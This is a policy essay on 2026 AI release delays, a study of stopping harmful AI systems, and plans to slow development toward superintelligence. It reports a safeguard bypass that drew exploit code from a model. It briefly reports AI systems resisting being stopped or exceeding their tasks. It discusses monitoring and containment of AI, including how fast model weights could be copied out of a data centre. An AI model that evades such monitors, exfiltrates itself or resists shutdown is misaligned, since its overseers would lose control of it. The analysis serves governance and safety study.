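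Politicians can capture a regulator too. A president might block a critic's model and approve a donor's. Written criteria, published reasons and appeals to a court would make this harder, as would leaving some power with the states. Congress has moved towards leaving states that power. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a June draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years. None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws. Representative Sara Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

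None of this helps if Congress passes nothing. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats take control of both chambers in January, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so a bill would need many Republican votes, and the SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, is more hopeful that Republicans have seen the consequences of doing nothing.

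An international body would better represent the people at risk. Aguirre reports that 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared in September that AI must stay under human control, but that President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. For now, an international panel could usefully assess the evidence, but it could not enforce a decision on the United States, where many of the leading companies are based.

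Voters have the best claim to decide how much danger is acceptable, because they would bear it, but they are badly placed to judge whether a particular safety case is sound. Elected legislators should therefore set the limit on risk, with a public vote before anything as large as superintelligence, and a regulator should decide whether a system meets that limit. Independent scientists could publish their own assessments so that the public would know if the regulator had ignored them.

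Any of these judges could postpone the decision forever. Officials are blamed for allowing a disaster but seldom for delaying a cure. California's nuclear law shows how a condition can become a ban when nobody has a duty to satisfy it. An AI law should therefore specify who must build each missing institution, by when and with what money.

Deadlines for the final decision are riskier. In 1992 Congress let the US Food and Drug Administration collect fees from drug companies to hire more reviewers, and the agency accepted target dates for its decisions in return. Reviews sped up, but Daniel Carpenter and his colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before their deadlines were more likely to be later withdrawn for safety reasons. An AI regulator that missed a deadline should therefore not have to approve the model. It could instead have to tell Congress what evidence was missing and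 who was responsible for producing it.

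## What happened when releases were held back in 2026?

AI companies and the US government held back four AI models in 2026 without a new law. Anthropic voluntarily kept one from the public, the government forced two more off the market with an export order, and OpenAI delayed a fourth at officials' request. The delays lasted weeks rather than years, but they are the best evidence so far on whether a release gate can work.

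### A head start for defenders

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to offer the model to the general public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw.

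Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers found them. It also offered up to $100 million of free use. Anthropic said at the time that its safety framework did not require these steps, so different managers could have sold the model without breaking the company's rules.

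In a May 22 update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers, and the model found flaws there faster than people could deal with them.

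| Stage reached by May 22 | Serious flaws in open-source projects |
|---|---|
| The model estimated that they existed | 6,202 |
| People had checked them | 1,752 |
| People had confirmed them as serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had told the maintainers (in some cases without a full check) | 530 |
| Maintainers had fixed them | 75 |

About six in seven of the flaws that Anthropic had reported were still open. The company expected many more fixes within the 90 days that maintainers customarily get, and thought maintainers had already made some fixes it didn't know about. But some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes. Anthropic had sped up the search for flaws far more than the repairs, which limited how much defenders could gain from their head start.

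In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and objects that Anthropic won't release the details. He is right that outsiders cannot check the totals, but Anthropic had a good reason for some of the secrecy, since details of an unfixed flaw help attackers. There is also outside evidence of the model's skill, as the UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks.

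Fortune (2026) reported in April that, despite the restrictions, an unauthorised group had gained access to the model, partly through a contractor, and had been using it, though apparently not for attacks. In June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). This let more defenders use the model but also created more places where access could leak.

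On May 22 Anthropic also wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to release such a model to the public. It released one eighteen days later. It used some of the time for safety, doubling the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before the launch. But Anthropic alone decided that the new safeguards were good enough, and it didn't make the release depend on how many flaws the defenders had fixed.

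### The June directive

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. The two were the same model with different safeguards, as were the later 5.1 versions. Only a small group of trusted cyber-defenders could use Mythos 5. Fable 5's safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block risky requests.

At 5:21 pm on June 12, the government ordered Anthropic to block every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. American export controls can cover technology shared with a foreign national inside the country as well as goods shipped abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were American, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

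Officials did not explain their security concern in the letter, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The cause turned out to be a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to find flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Most of this account comes from Anthropic. The law professor Oren Perez notes in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that the government has neither published the directive nor stated its legal basis.

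Anthropic objected that the technique was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws without any trick. It later tested eight other models, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could reproduce the exploit demonstration. It also warned that applying this standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases, because probably none can make a model impossible to trick. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts".

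If those tests were sound, withdrawing Fable 5 denied attackers very little. But officials did not have the results on June 12. They had evidence that someone had bypassed the model's safeguards, and two months earlier Anthropic had considered its predecessor too dangerous to release. Stopping first and checking afterwards is reasonable in that situation, provided the check is quick and the company knows what it has to prove.

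The check took two weeks for some users and nearly three for the rest. On June 26 the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the evidence behind the return, which included the comparison with other models and a new classifier Anthropic had trained. The classifier blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also refused harmless coding requests more often. Researchers at CAISI, the federal testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong.

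That leaves it unclear why the suspension ended. If the old safeguards were already so strong, the new classifier may have mattered less than the comparison tests or the negotiations. And if the technique was dangerous, blocking it did nothing to stop the next one, which Anthropic itself expected someone to find. Officials had published no standard for ending the suspension, so nobody outside the talks can tell whether Anthropic met one.

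Anthropic has since begun drafting a possible standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The companies would score each method of bypassing safeguards on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily people can find it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first measure if weaker models could do the same work. Officials could set a threshold on such a scale before the next case, though they would want someone outside the companies to do the scoring.

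The scale would also be limited to misuse by people. In July, the month Fable 5 returned, Mythos 5 went beyond its task in a British test and affected real people, a problem unrelated to the Amazon technique.

### OpenAI's two-week wait

OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices asked the company to limit the model to a few partners at first. No American government had previously made such a request before a launch.

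On June 26 OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month and had not expected them to approve each customer. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI accepted the arrangement as a short-term step but said it should not become "the long-term default", partly because it kept good tools from cyber-defenders. The company also reported that Sol, the strongest version, had found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but had not built a complete working attack by itself.

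CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission, which a White House official denied: "No such permission is required or granted." Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but did not describe them, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). The public therefore cannot judge whether the delay made the model any safer.

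The delay rested on voluntary testing agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI made theirs in August 2024 and have since renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar ones in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave testers versions with weaker safeguards or none, to show what a model could do.

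These agreements let officials examine a model but not forbid its release, so OpenAI could have refused the request. But the government had just forced a competitor's two best models off the market, which probably made refusing look unwise.

### What the executive order leaves out

President Trump signed Executive Order 14,409 on June 2, ten days before the directive to Anthropic. The White House had abruptly put off signing a nearly identical draft in late May, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier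 models".

Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and could work with officials to select those partners. OpenAI and the White House were in effect improvising this process in June, before the agencies had designed it.

Trump declined to go further. Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for a new model. That wording does not ban mandatory approval, although the White House official who spoke to Axios treated it as a ban. A later clause preserves whatever authority agencies already have under other laws, so the Commerce Department could use export controls against Anthropic without contradicting the order.

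A company needed no permission to launch a model, but the government could take it away three days later without publishing its reasons. Under a licensing system, developers would at least know the standard in advance. The order's testing process is also limited to cyberattacks, so it would not cover a model that could help make a biological weapon or that pursued its own goals.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

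Perez has studied what happens in less prominent cases. He started with 1,480 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near harms, and used 80 of them to develop his questions. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then independently coded the other 1,400 for whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and what could have stopped it. Perez resolved their disagreements under rules he had registered beforehand and decided many of the hardest cases himself. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, which left 1,213.

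| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 |
| A private decision, such as the developer withdrawing it | 76 |
| An order from an agency or official | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| A built-in technical cutoff | 32 |

About 80% of the incidents involved no stop. Perez did not count a withdrawal as a stop if it came after the harm was complete. In 2016, for example, a security robot in a California shopping mall knocked into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but nobody had interrupted the harm.

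In 340 of the 972 cases, somebody had the means to stop the system and did not use them. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but Perez judged that legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126. The pattern reversed for agents, which act over many steps with little supervision. Technology was missing in 30 of the 35 agent cases. A new law would not be enough to stop systems like those, because somebody would first have to build the technology to do it.

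The 80% figure doesn't measure the chance that a dangerous frontier model would go unstopped, because the database lists things that went wrong and would seldom include a stop that quietly prevented harm. Most entries concern harms such as deepfakes, defamation and misinformation, and only about a tenth involve agents. Perez also used a snapshot from May 2026, before the government's intervention against Anthropic.

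Perez's coding also has weaknesses. The two models agreed about what had stopped the system in 80% of incidents, but about what could have stopped it in only 60%. Some agreement would be expected by chance, because most incidents had the same answer. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.46 and 0.32. When Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed, he changed five. He also classed deepfakes that spread through online platforms as a legal gap rather than a technical one, and the figure of 506 depends heavily on that choice. The finding that most reported harms were not stopped is more reliable, since resolving the disputed cases the other way would raise the share to about 86%.

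Perez also surveyed forty instruments for governing AI, including laws, technical standards and company frameworks. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system or to make stopping possible, and only three of those apply to a system while it is running. None fully specifies how the parties should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when operation may resume. In June, Anthropic faced the lack of complete rules on when operation may resume.

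### A finished product and a superintelligence

The 2026 cases show that companies will hold back a valuable model voluntarily, at officials' request, or under their orders.

| Model | Who held it back | Legal power used | Length of the wait | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | None | Nine weeks, until the public got Fable 5 | Anthropic judged its new safeguards strong enough |
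| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The Commerce Department | Export controls | Up to 19 days | Comparison tests, a new classifier and government testing |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the White House's request | None | 13 days | Government testing and undisclosed changes |

The government took Fable 5 off the market within hours but needed more than two weeks to let it back, even though the technical question was narrow. Officials had to find out whether one known technique gave attackers anything new, and they could compare Fable 5 with several similar models. With the first superintelligence, they would have to find out whether it was safe at all, and they would have no similar model to compare it with.

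Fable 5 was also easy to switch off because Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled the computers it ran on, and because Anthropic obeyed the order. Obeying cost Anthropic a few weeks of sales. A company with the first superintelligence might lose a decisive lead over every rival, so it would have much more reason to resist an order or hide the system. The system might resist as well. Perez found only two incidents in which an AI system resisted being stopped. In one, a robotaxi pulled away from a police officer. In the other, a chatbot kept returning to a political topic despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. We can't infer much from either incident about a system cleverer than the people trying to stop it.

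Holding back a release also leaves the developer free to use the model. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for six weeks before the public heard of it, and the company launched Mythos 5 only nine weeks after that. The June directive restricted use inside the company, but only by barring foreign employees. To hold back a superintelligence before it became dangerous, officials would have to step in much earlier, probably without a demonstration like Amazon's to justify the order.

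## What would a planned delay look like?

Companies and officials improvised the delays of 2026 and later worked out how to end them. Three proposals try to settle the terms in advance. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, recommends about ten years of slower development under a deal between the United States and China. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, have drafted an international agreement to stop progress towards superintelligence until it can go ahead safely. Amodei wants companies to keep developing AI, but more slowly and with outsiders checking their work.

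### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes year by year the delay its six authors would like to see, which they call Plan A. At the start of the scenario, companies are on course to build superintelligence in 2030. In 2029 the US and China agree not to race. AI keeps improving under joint rules until about 2035, when it matches the best human experts. The two countries then hold it at that level until 2040.

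*Plan A* is written as a story because its authors think most AI policies prove unworkable when somebody tries to describe in detail how they would succeed. They offer it as a recommendation rather than a forecast. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the American government makes only good decisions in the story because the authors wanted it to. Other countries pursue their own interests and try to thwart America when they would benefit. China signs the agreement because it shares American worries about AI, and because it is behind and would benefit from enforced parity.

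The plan has four principles: buying time, open research, wide diffusion and reversibility.

To gain time, the two countries move nearly all AI chips into data centres that both can inspect, and they limit how capable any model may be. They raise the limit together from the early 2030s. Companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba keep training and selling models within the limit. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan is for development to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

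Open research means that companies publish all their work on AI. Rival researchers can then see how a model was trained and object if its developer took a dangerous shortcut or gave it a hidden loyalty. But companies lose their trade secrets.

Plan A spreads AI widely so that no one company or country ends up with all the power. Dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and people in every country can use the resulting models. AI makes the economy grow so fast that Americans receive a dividend, which starts at $25,000 a person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, when only 8% of them have paid jobs. Plan A is slow only compared with a race to superintelligence, and courts, schools and tax offices would still face more change in a few years than they have ever had to absorb.

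Reversibility means that people can still turn back if something goes wrong. One proposal is for the great powers to establish "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each could destroy the others' data centres. A country that broke the deal would risk losing the chips it needed to profit from doing so.

### Putting AI to work on alignment

Plan A stops at the level of top human experts for two reasons. AI systems at that level would be similar enough to today's that current alignment methods might more or less work on them. If those methods failed, guards and monitors could probably still contain the systems, but they could not contain a superintelligence.

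To contain the models, guards would search everyone who enters or leaves a data centre. AI systems from other companies and countries would monitor everything the models do and report anything suspicious to people. Researchers would also deliberately build some misaligned models, under even tighter control, to see what they try.

Alexander adds that the connections to the outside would be so slow that copying a model out would take decades. At ten kilobytes a second, copying a ten-terabyte model would take about 32 years. But a data centre that sent text to a million people at once, at 100 bytes a second each, would need a connection 10,000 times as fast. If nobody checked the traffic, someone could copy the model out in little more than a day. The safeguard therefore suits research centres much better than centres that serve the public, and Plan A needs both.

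Once researchers trust the contained systems' honesty enough, they set billions of them to work on alignment. Alexander expects them to put in tens of billions of researcher-years. He allows about ten years for this stage, although the story's dates leave only five. People could read only a tiny fraction of the results, so other AI systems would have to do most of the checking. At best, the researchers would replace today's kind of AI with a more mathematical kind whose good behaviour they could prove.

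The restart then happens in two steps. First, once people are very certain that the human-level systems are fully aligned, they give those systems the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons. The authors guess this might happen around 2040. Elected leaders still make policy, but an AI would refuse an order to launch missiles during a coup. Second, the AI systems advise on when to build superintelligence. In the story, work on it begins almost immediately, which Alexander says is only "for narrative flow". If the systems advised waiting until 2100, he would wait.

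People would therefore decide whether to trust human-level AI, and that AI would largely decide when superintelligence was safe. A mistake in the first decision would carry over into the second and be hard to undo. The principle of reversibility would hold only until the handover, because control of nuclear weapons would be extremely hard to take back from a hostile system.

The paper argues against waiting much longer than 2040, because the deal is likely to weaken with age. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026. The paper also assumes that a cheating country could hide about 1.5% of its chips and might build something decisive with them after a decade or more. These are good reasons for a time limit, but a deadline would put pressure on officials to declare the AI systems trustworthy just when the evidence needed the most careful review.

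### The authors' own odds

In an interview on the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, summarised by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo put the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5% to 20%. Even if it does, he saw roughly a 15% chance of catastrophe. Together, those figures give a 4% to 17% chance that the world adopts such a plan and avoids catastrophe. He has since revised his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt it, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

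A 15% risk is uncomfortably high for the most careful plan on offer. Lifland, one of the co-authors, wants the risk to be very small before anyone builds superintelligence. The figure also seems odd for a plan that restarts only when people are "very certain." The risk is this high partly because the deal could collapse early, and partly because the people in charge could be certain but wrong. In the possible failures that Lifland and his co-authors describe, regulators defer too much to the companies, and officials approve a weak safety case because they want to have succeeded.

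Defenders of Plan A would reply that it should be compared with the present course. If Christiano's estimate of 50% for racing ahead at full speed and Kokotajlo's 15% for Plan A are both right, the plan would remove more than two-thirds of the danger.

### Too slow, too fast or too trusting

In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz says the loudest objection, and in some ways the best, is that superintelligence is not coming soon, so there is nothing to slow down. Alexander concedes that if AI produces only a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, he is "wrong about everything". In that case the ceiling would do little harm, because AI would seldom reach it. But the inspections would still be expensive, and companies that had to publish all their research would have less reason to fund it.

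Other people think superintelligence is near and want its benefits sooner. Plan A is easier to defend to them than most delays. Bostrom calculated that waiting does less harm if medicine improves in the meantime, and Plan A would have vast numbers of expert-level AI systems working on medicine from about 2035. Alexander expects a cure for cancer that year. If he is even roughly right, a five-year pause at that level would lead to far fewer deaths than a five-year pause today.

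MIRI's researchers are among the critics who find Plan A too fast. They want to stop before AI can automate AI research, whereas Plan A deliberately builds AI that can, and then runs billions of these systems. A single serious escape could end the plan. Some critics also worry that open research could reveal a far more efficient way to train AI, which might let a small group build superintelligence on chips that no inspector was tracking.

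Secrecy would create a different problem, because if only the American and Chinese governments knew the method, either could run it in a hidden data centre and outside scientists would not know what to look for. Plan A tries to avoid this dilemma by both slowing and publishing research on algorithms. That will work only if regulators can tell a dangerous line of research from a useful one before anyone finishes it.

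The charge that Plan A trusts governments too much is harder to answer. Plan A simply assumes that the American president is wise. It then says ordinary politicians would keep making good choices through the 2030s because AI forecasters would be so reliable that voters and officials would follow their advice. But those forecasters would come from the same companies and training methods that the plan treats as untrustworthy, and governments would need good judgement years before they had proof that the advice was honest.

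When people say governments will never do this, Mowshowitz answers ["Not with that attitude"]. He thinks anyone who believes that should work on an alternative. In *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further work, Larsen (2026) says the team still has "tons of uncertainty" and asks others to write rival scenarios in the same detail. That is reasonable, since most competing plans are too vague to criticise this closely.

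### A halt until superintelligence is safe

MIRI's proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is much simpler. It shows how governments might carry out the prohibition that the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement called for. The AI Futures Project calls it Plan S and treats it as a serious alternative to its own plan.

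The agreement would limit training by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | The coalition must approve and monitor it |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

The upper limit is low. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations as the limit would allow, so nobody could legally train it again. People could keep using AI that already existed.

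Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which are powerful AI chips made by Nvidia, outside a monitored site. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at a typical 40% of their top speed, they would reach the lower limit in about 18 days, so a small laboratory could break the monitoring rule quite easily. Reaching the upper limit, beyond which runs are banned, would take five years.

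If better methods halved the compute needed to train an equally capable model each year, a legal training run five years from now could match one that uses 32 times as much compute today. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. Inspectors would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce this ban, because monitoring electricity use wouldn't reveal new ideas.

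An executive council would govern the agreement. The United States and China would be its first members, and other powerful states could join later. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections. The coalition would press reluctant countries with sanctions and visa bans, and would disrupt their work on superintelligence if necessary.

The halt would last "for as long as is necessary to solve critical alignment challenges", which Scher and colleagues say could take decades. The council could change the training limits while the agreement was in force. Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say in such changes, so that the agreement can adapt quickly. Having few parties decide would also make it easier for two governments to relax the limits for reasons unrelated to safety.

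Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI, surrendering America's technological lead, hurting financial markets and creating some openings for authoritarian rule. They accept these drawbacks because they regard even a 10% chance of extinction as intolerable.

The best argument against the halt is that it might stop the research needed to end it, because alignment researchers could not test their ideas on the systems they worry about most. Some supporters of a long halt hope to use the time to raise human intelligence, perhaps through genetics, so that smarter people can solve alignment. A genetic approach that involved children would not help until they had grown up.

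Cheating would also bring a bigger advantage than under Plan A. A secret project with a small share of the world's chips could pull ahead if lawful AI development stopped, but it would have trouble overtaking lawful AI that kept improving.

The proposal has also dated quickly. Scher and colleagues believed it would be enough if governments adopted it in late 2025. Seven months later, Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing most of the company's code. An agreement that let people keep using existing models would now leave them with capable research assistants, so it would have to rely more on its ban on research.

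### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published his plan in September 2026, two months after the break-ins by OpenAI's agents. He feared that within six to twelve months, a similar but more capable group of agents could hijack computers to take over the internet, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed three steps, which could overlap.

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company admits outside evaluators of the kind that Anthropic now hosts.
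2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. They would need their governments' help, partly because competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to produce less.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. Amodei would keep America's restrictions on chip exports to China while they talk.

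*Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes a reply in which Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. None of the steps stops training in general. A company would take as long as it needed to make each model safe, and the evaluators would confirm that it had done so.

In November, Amodei gave three reasons for rejecting a halt: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are too large to give up, and he believes companies can build it safely. The benefits matter to him personally because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. But *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that he would support a pause if it was global and verifiable and included China. The other two plans propose something similar, so much of his disagreement with them is about whether China would agree to a pause and could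 be made to comply.

He hopes his plan will gain a year or two without losing America's lead, but Scher and colleagues estimated that a Chinese company would catch up about six months after an American pause. If American companies worked at half speed while Chinese companies kept their current pace, the lead would disappear after a year, and the Americans would have gained only six months.

The Americans could gain more time if the slowdown also held China back. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect it would, because Chinese companies learn from American models and could steal American methods. If China slowed to three-quarters of its normal speed, the lead would last two years and the Americans would gain one year. That is the bottom of Amodei's range and far less than the many years Lifland wants.

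Westover (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* against letting each model proceed once outside auditors accept the case for its safety. He compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. He also argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, and that auditors under commercial pressure would end up approving weak ones. This second argument is also a problem for Plan A, because its restart depends on such a case, although Plan A allows years of research before anyone has to make it.

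Others object to who is proposing the slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. In a companion post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. This is a good reason to write the steps into law, where they would bind Anthropic too, and Amodei has since asked for that.

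Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest a rule that needs less judgement. Companies would publish how they divide their compute, auditors would check the figures, and no company could use more than 15% of its compute to make AI more capable. In one illustration, a company currently uses 64%. Larsen and Dean estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the period of very rapid progress by a year. They think a year is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use the time to negotiate Plan A or MIRI's agreement.

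### What would end each delay?

All three plans depend on outside inspectors, and all three eventually involve China. They differ most in how they end.

| | Plan A | MIRI's agreement | Amodei's steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stops | Models above a shared ceiling | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Only models that are not yet safe enough |
| For how long | About 2029 to 2040 | Possibly decades | An extra year or two |
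| Who enforces it | The US and China | A coalition led by the US and China | Companies first, then governments |
| What ends it | People trust human-level AI, which then advises on superintelligence | Researchers solve alignment | Evaluators confirm that each model is safe |
| If the evidence stays unclear | The ceiling holds while the deal weakens | The halt continues | The company may proceed unless a law stops it |

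Suppose in 2035 a company has a model as capable as the best human experts. It passes every test, but researchers cannot explain how it makes decisions. Under Amodei's steps, evaluators might well approve it, and the company could start using it to build a successor. Under Plan A, the model would stay in a guarded data centre and work on alignment. MIRI's agreement would have prohibited anyone from training it.

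The evidence will probably be unclear in this way, so the last row of the table may matter more than the dates. MIRI's agreement carries the greatest risk of a permanent ban because it has no deadline. Amodei's steps carry a greater risk of a premature launch, at least until a regulator can block a model.

The AI Futures Project would try several of these measures in turn. Lifland wants American companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. The government would then try to negotiate Plan A or MIRI's agreement. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing. But the two governments would need to agree beforehand on how the delay would end, because Plan A calls for an enormous expansion of data centres in the 2030s, which a country preparing to wait for decades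 would not want.

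## Could rival companies and states be held to a delay?

Any delay could fail if one developer keeps racing while the others wait. Countries and companies may all prefer a joint delay to a joint race, but still race because each fears being the only one to stop. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this problem with illustrative payoffs for two countries, one of them ahead in AI. The first number in each cell is the leader's payoff, and the second is the follower's.

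| | Follower pauses | Follower races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| Leader races | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

If the follower pauses, the leader gets a payoff of 3.2 by racing and 2.5 by pausing. If the follower races, the leader gets 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by pausing. Racing is better for the leader in both cases, and the follower faces the same choice. So both race and get 1.0, although both would get 2.5 if they both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

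Gan assumes that control over advanced AI is worth four times as much as survival alone. He sets the chance of catastrophe at 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both do. The dilemma depends on these numbers, and nobody knows their true values. If racing alone carried a risk above 34%, a country would do better to pause, provided its rival paused too. Convincing leaders that superintelligence is dangerous could therefore partly replace inspections. But each country would still need to know that the other had stopped, because pausing while its rival raced would still be its worst outcome.

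Rival companies in one country are easier to hold to a delay than rival states, because their government can impose the same limit on all of them and punish any that break it. No government has that power over both the United States and China.

### What the developers asked for

On July 28, 2026, AI company employees published the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. Mowshowitz counts 1,224 signatures and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Nolan (2026) reports that senior executives were among the signers (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signers wrote that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

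The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to slow AI development, a request that the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* describes as vague. The Decoder notes that the letter does not call for a stop or a pause, and that its signers disagree among themselves. Leo Gao of OpenAI went further, saying, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race," according to Axios.

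The letter is good evidence that many developers believe they are in a prisoner's dilemma, but much weaker evidence that they would accept a slowdown. A company that asks for a way to slow AI development gives up nothing until someone uses it.

### How one country could check another

Verification lets one party check whether another is keeping an agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains how it might work between governments that expect each other to cheat.

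Each country would begin by declaring its AI data centres and the number of chips in them. Foreign inspectors would visit, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none were removed. This needs no new technology, but governments would have to let the inspectors in.

Inspectors would then look for chips that nobody had declared. Scher and Thiergart propose mostly tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for hidden buildings, because a handful of factories make nearly all advanced chips. If those factories shipped ten million chips and countries declared 9.8 million, inspectors would know that 200,000 were missing. Smuggled chips and chips sold before the tracking began would be harder to find.

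Future chips could also report where they are. A chip would answer signals from servers in known places, and the servers would time its replies. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. The method fails if somebody extracts the secret key that identifies the chip, since another machine could then answer in its place.

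Inspectors would next have to check what the chips are doing. Each data centre would keep a log of its work, and inspectors would verify enough of it to show that no prohibited training run could fit in the unverified part. A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips has 72 million chip-hours available each month, and a training run at the upper limit in MIRI's draft agreement would use only about 700,000, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of those chip-hours.

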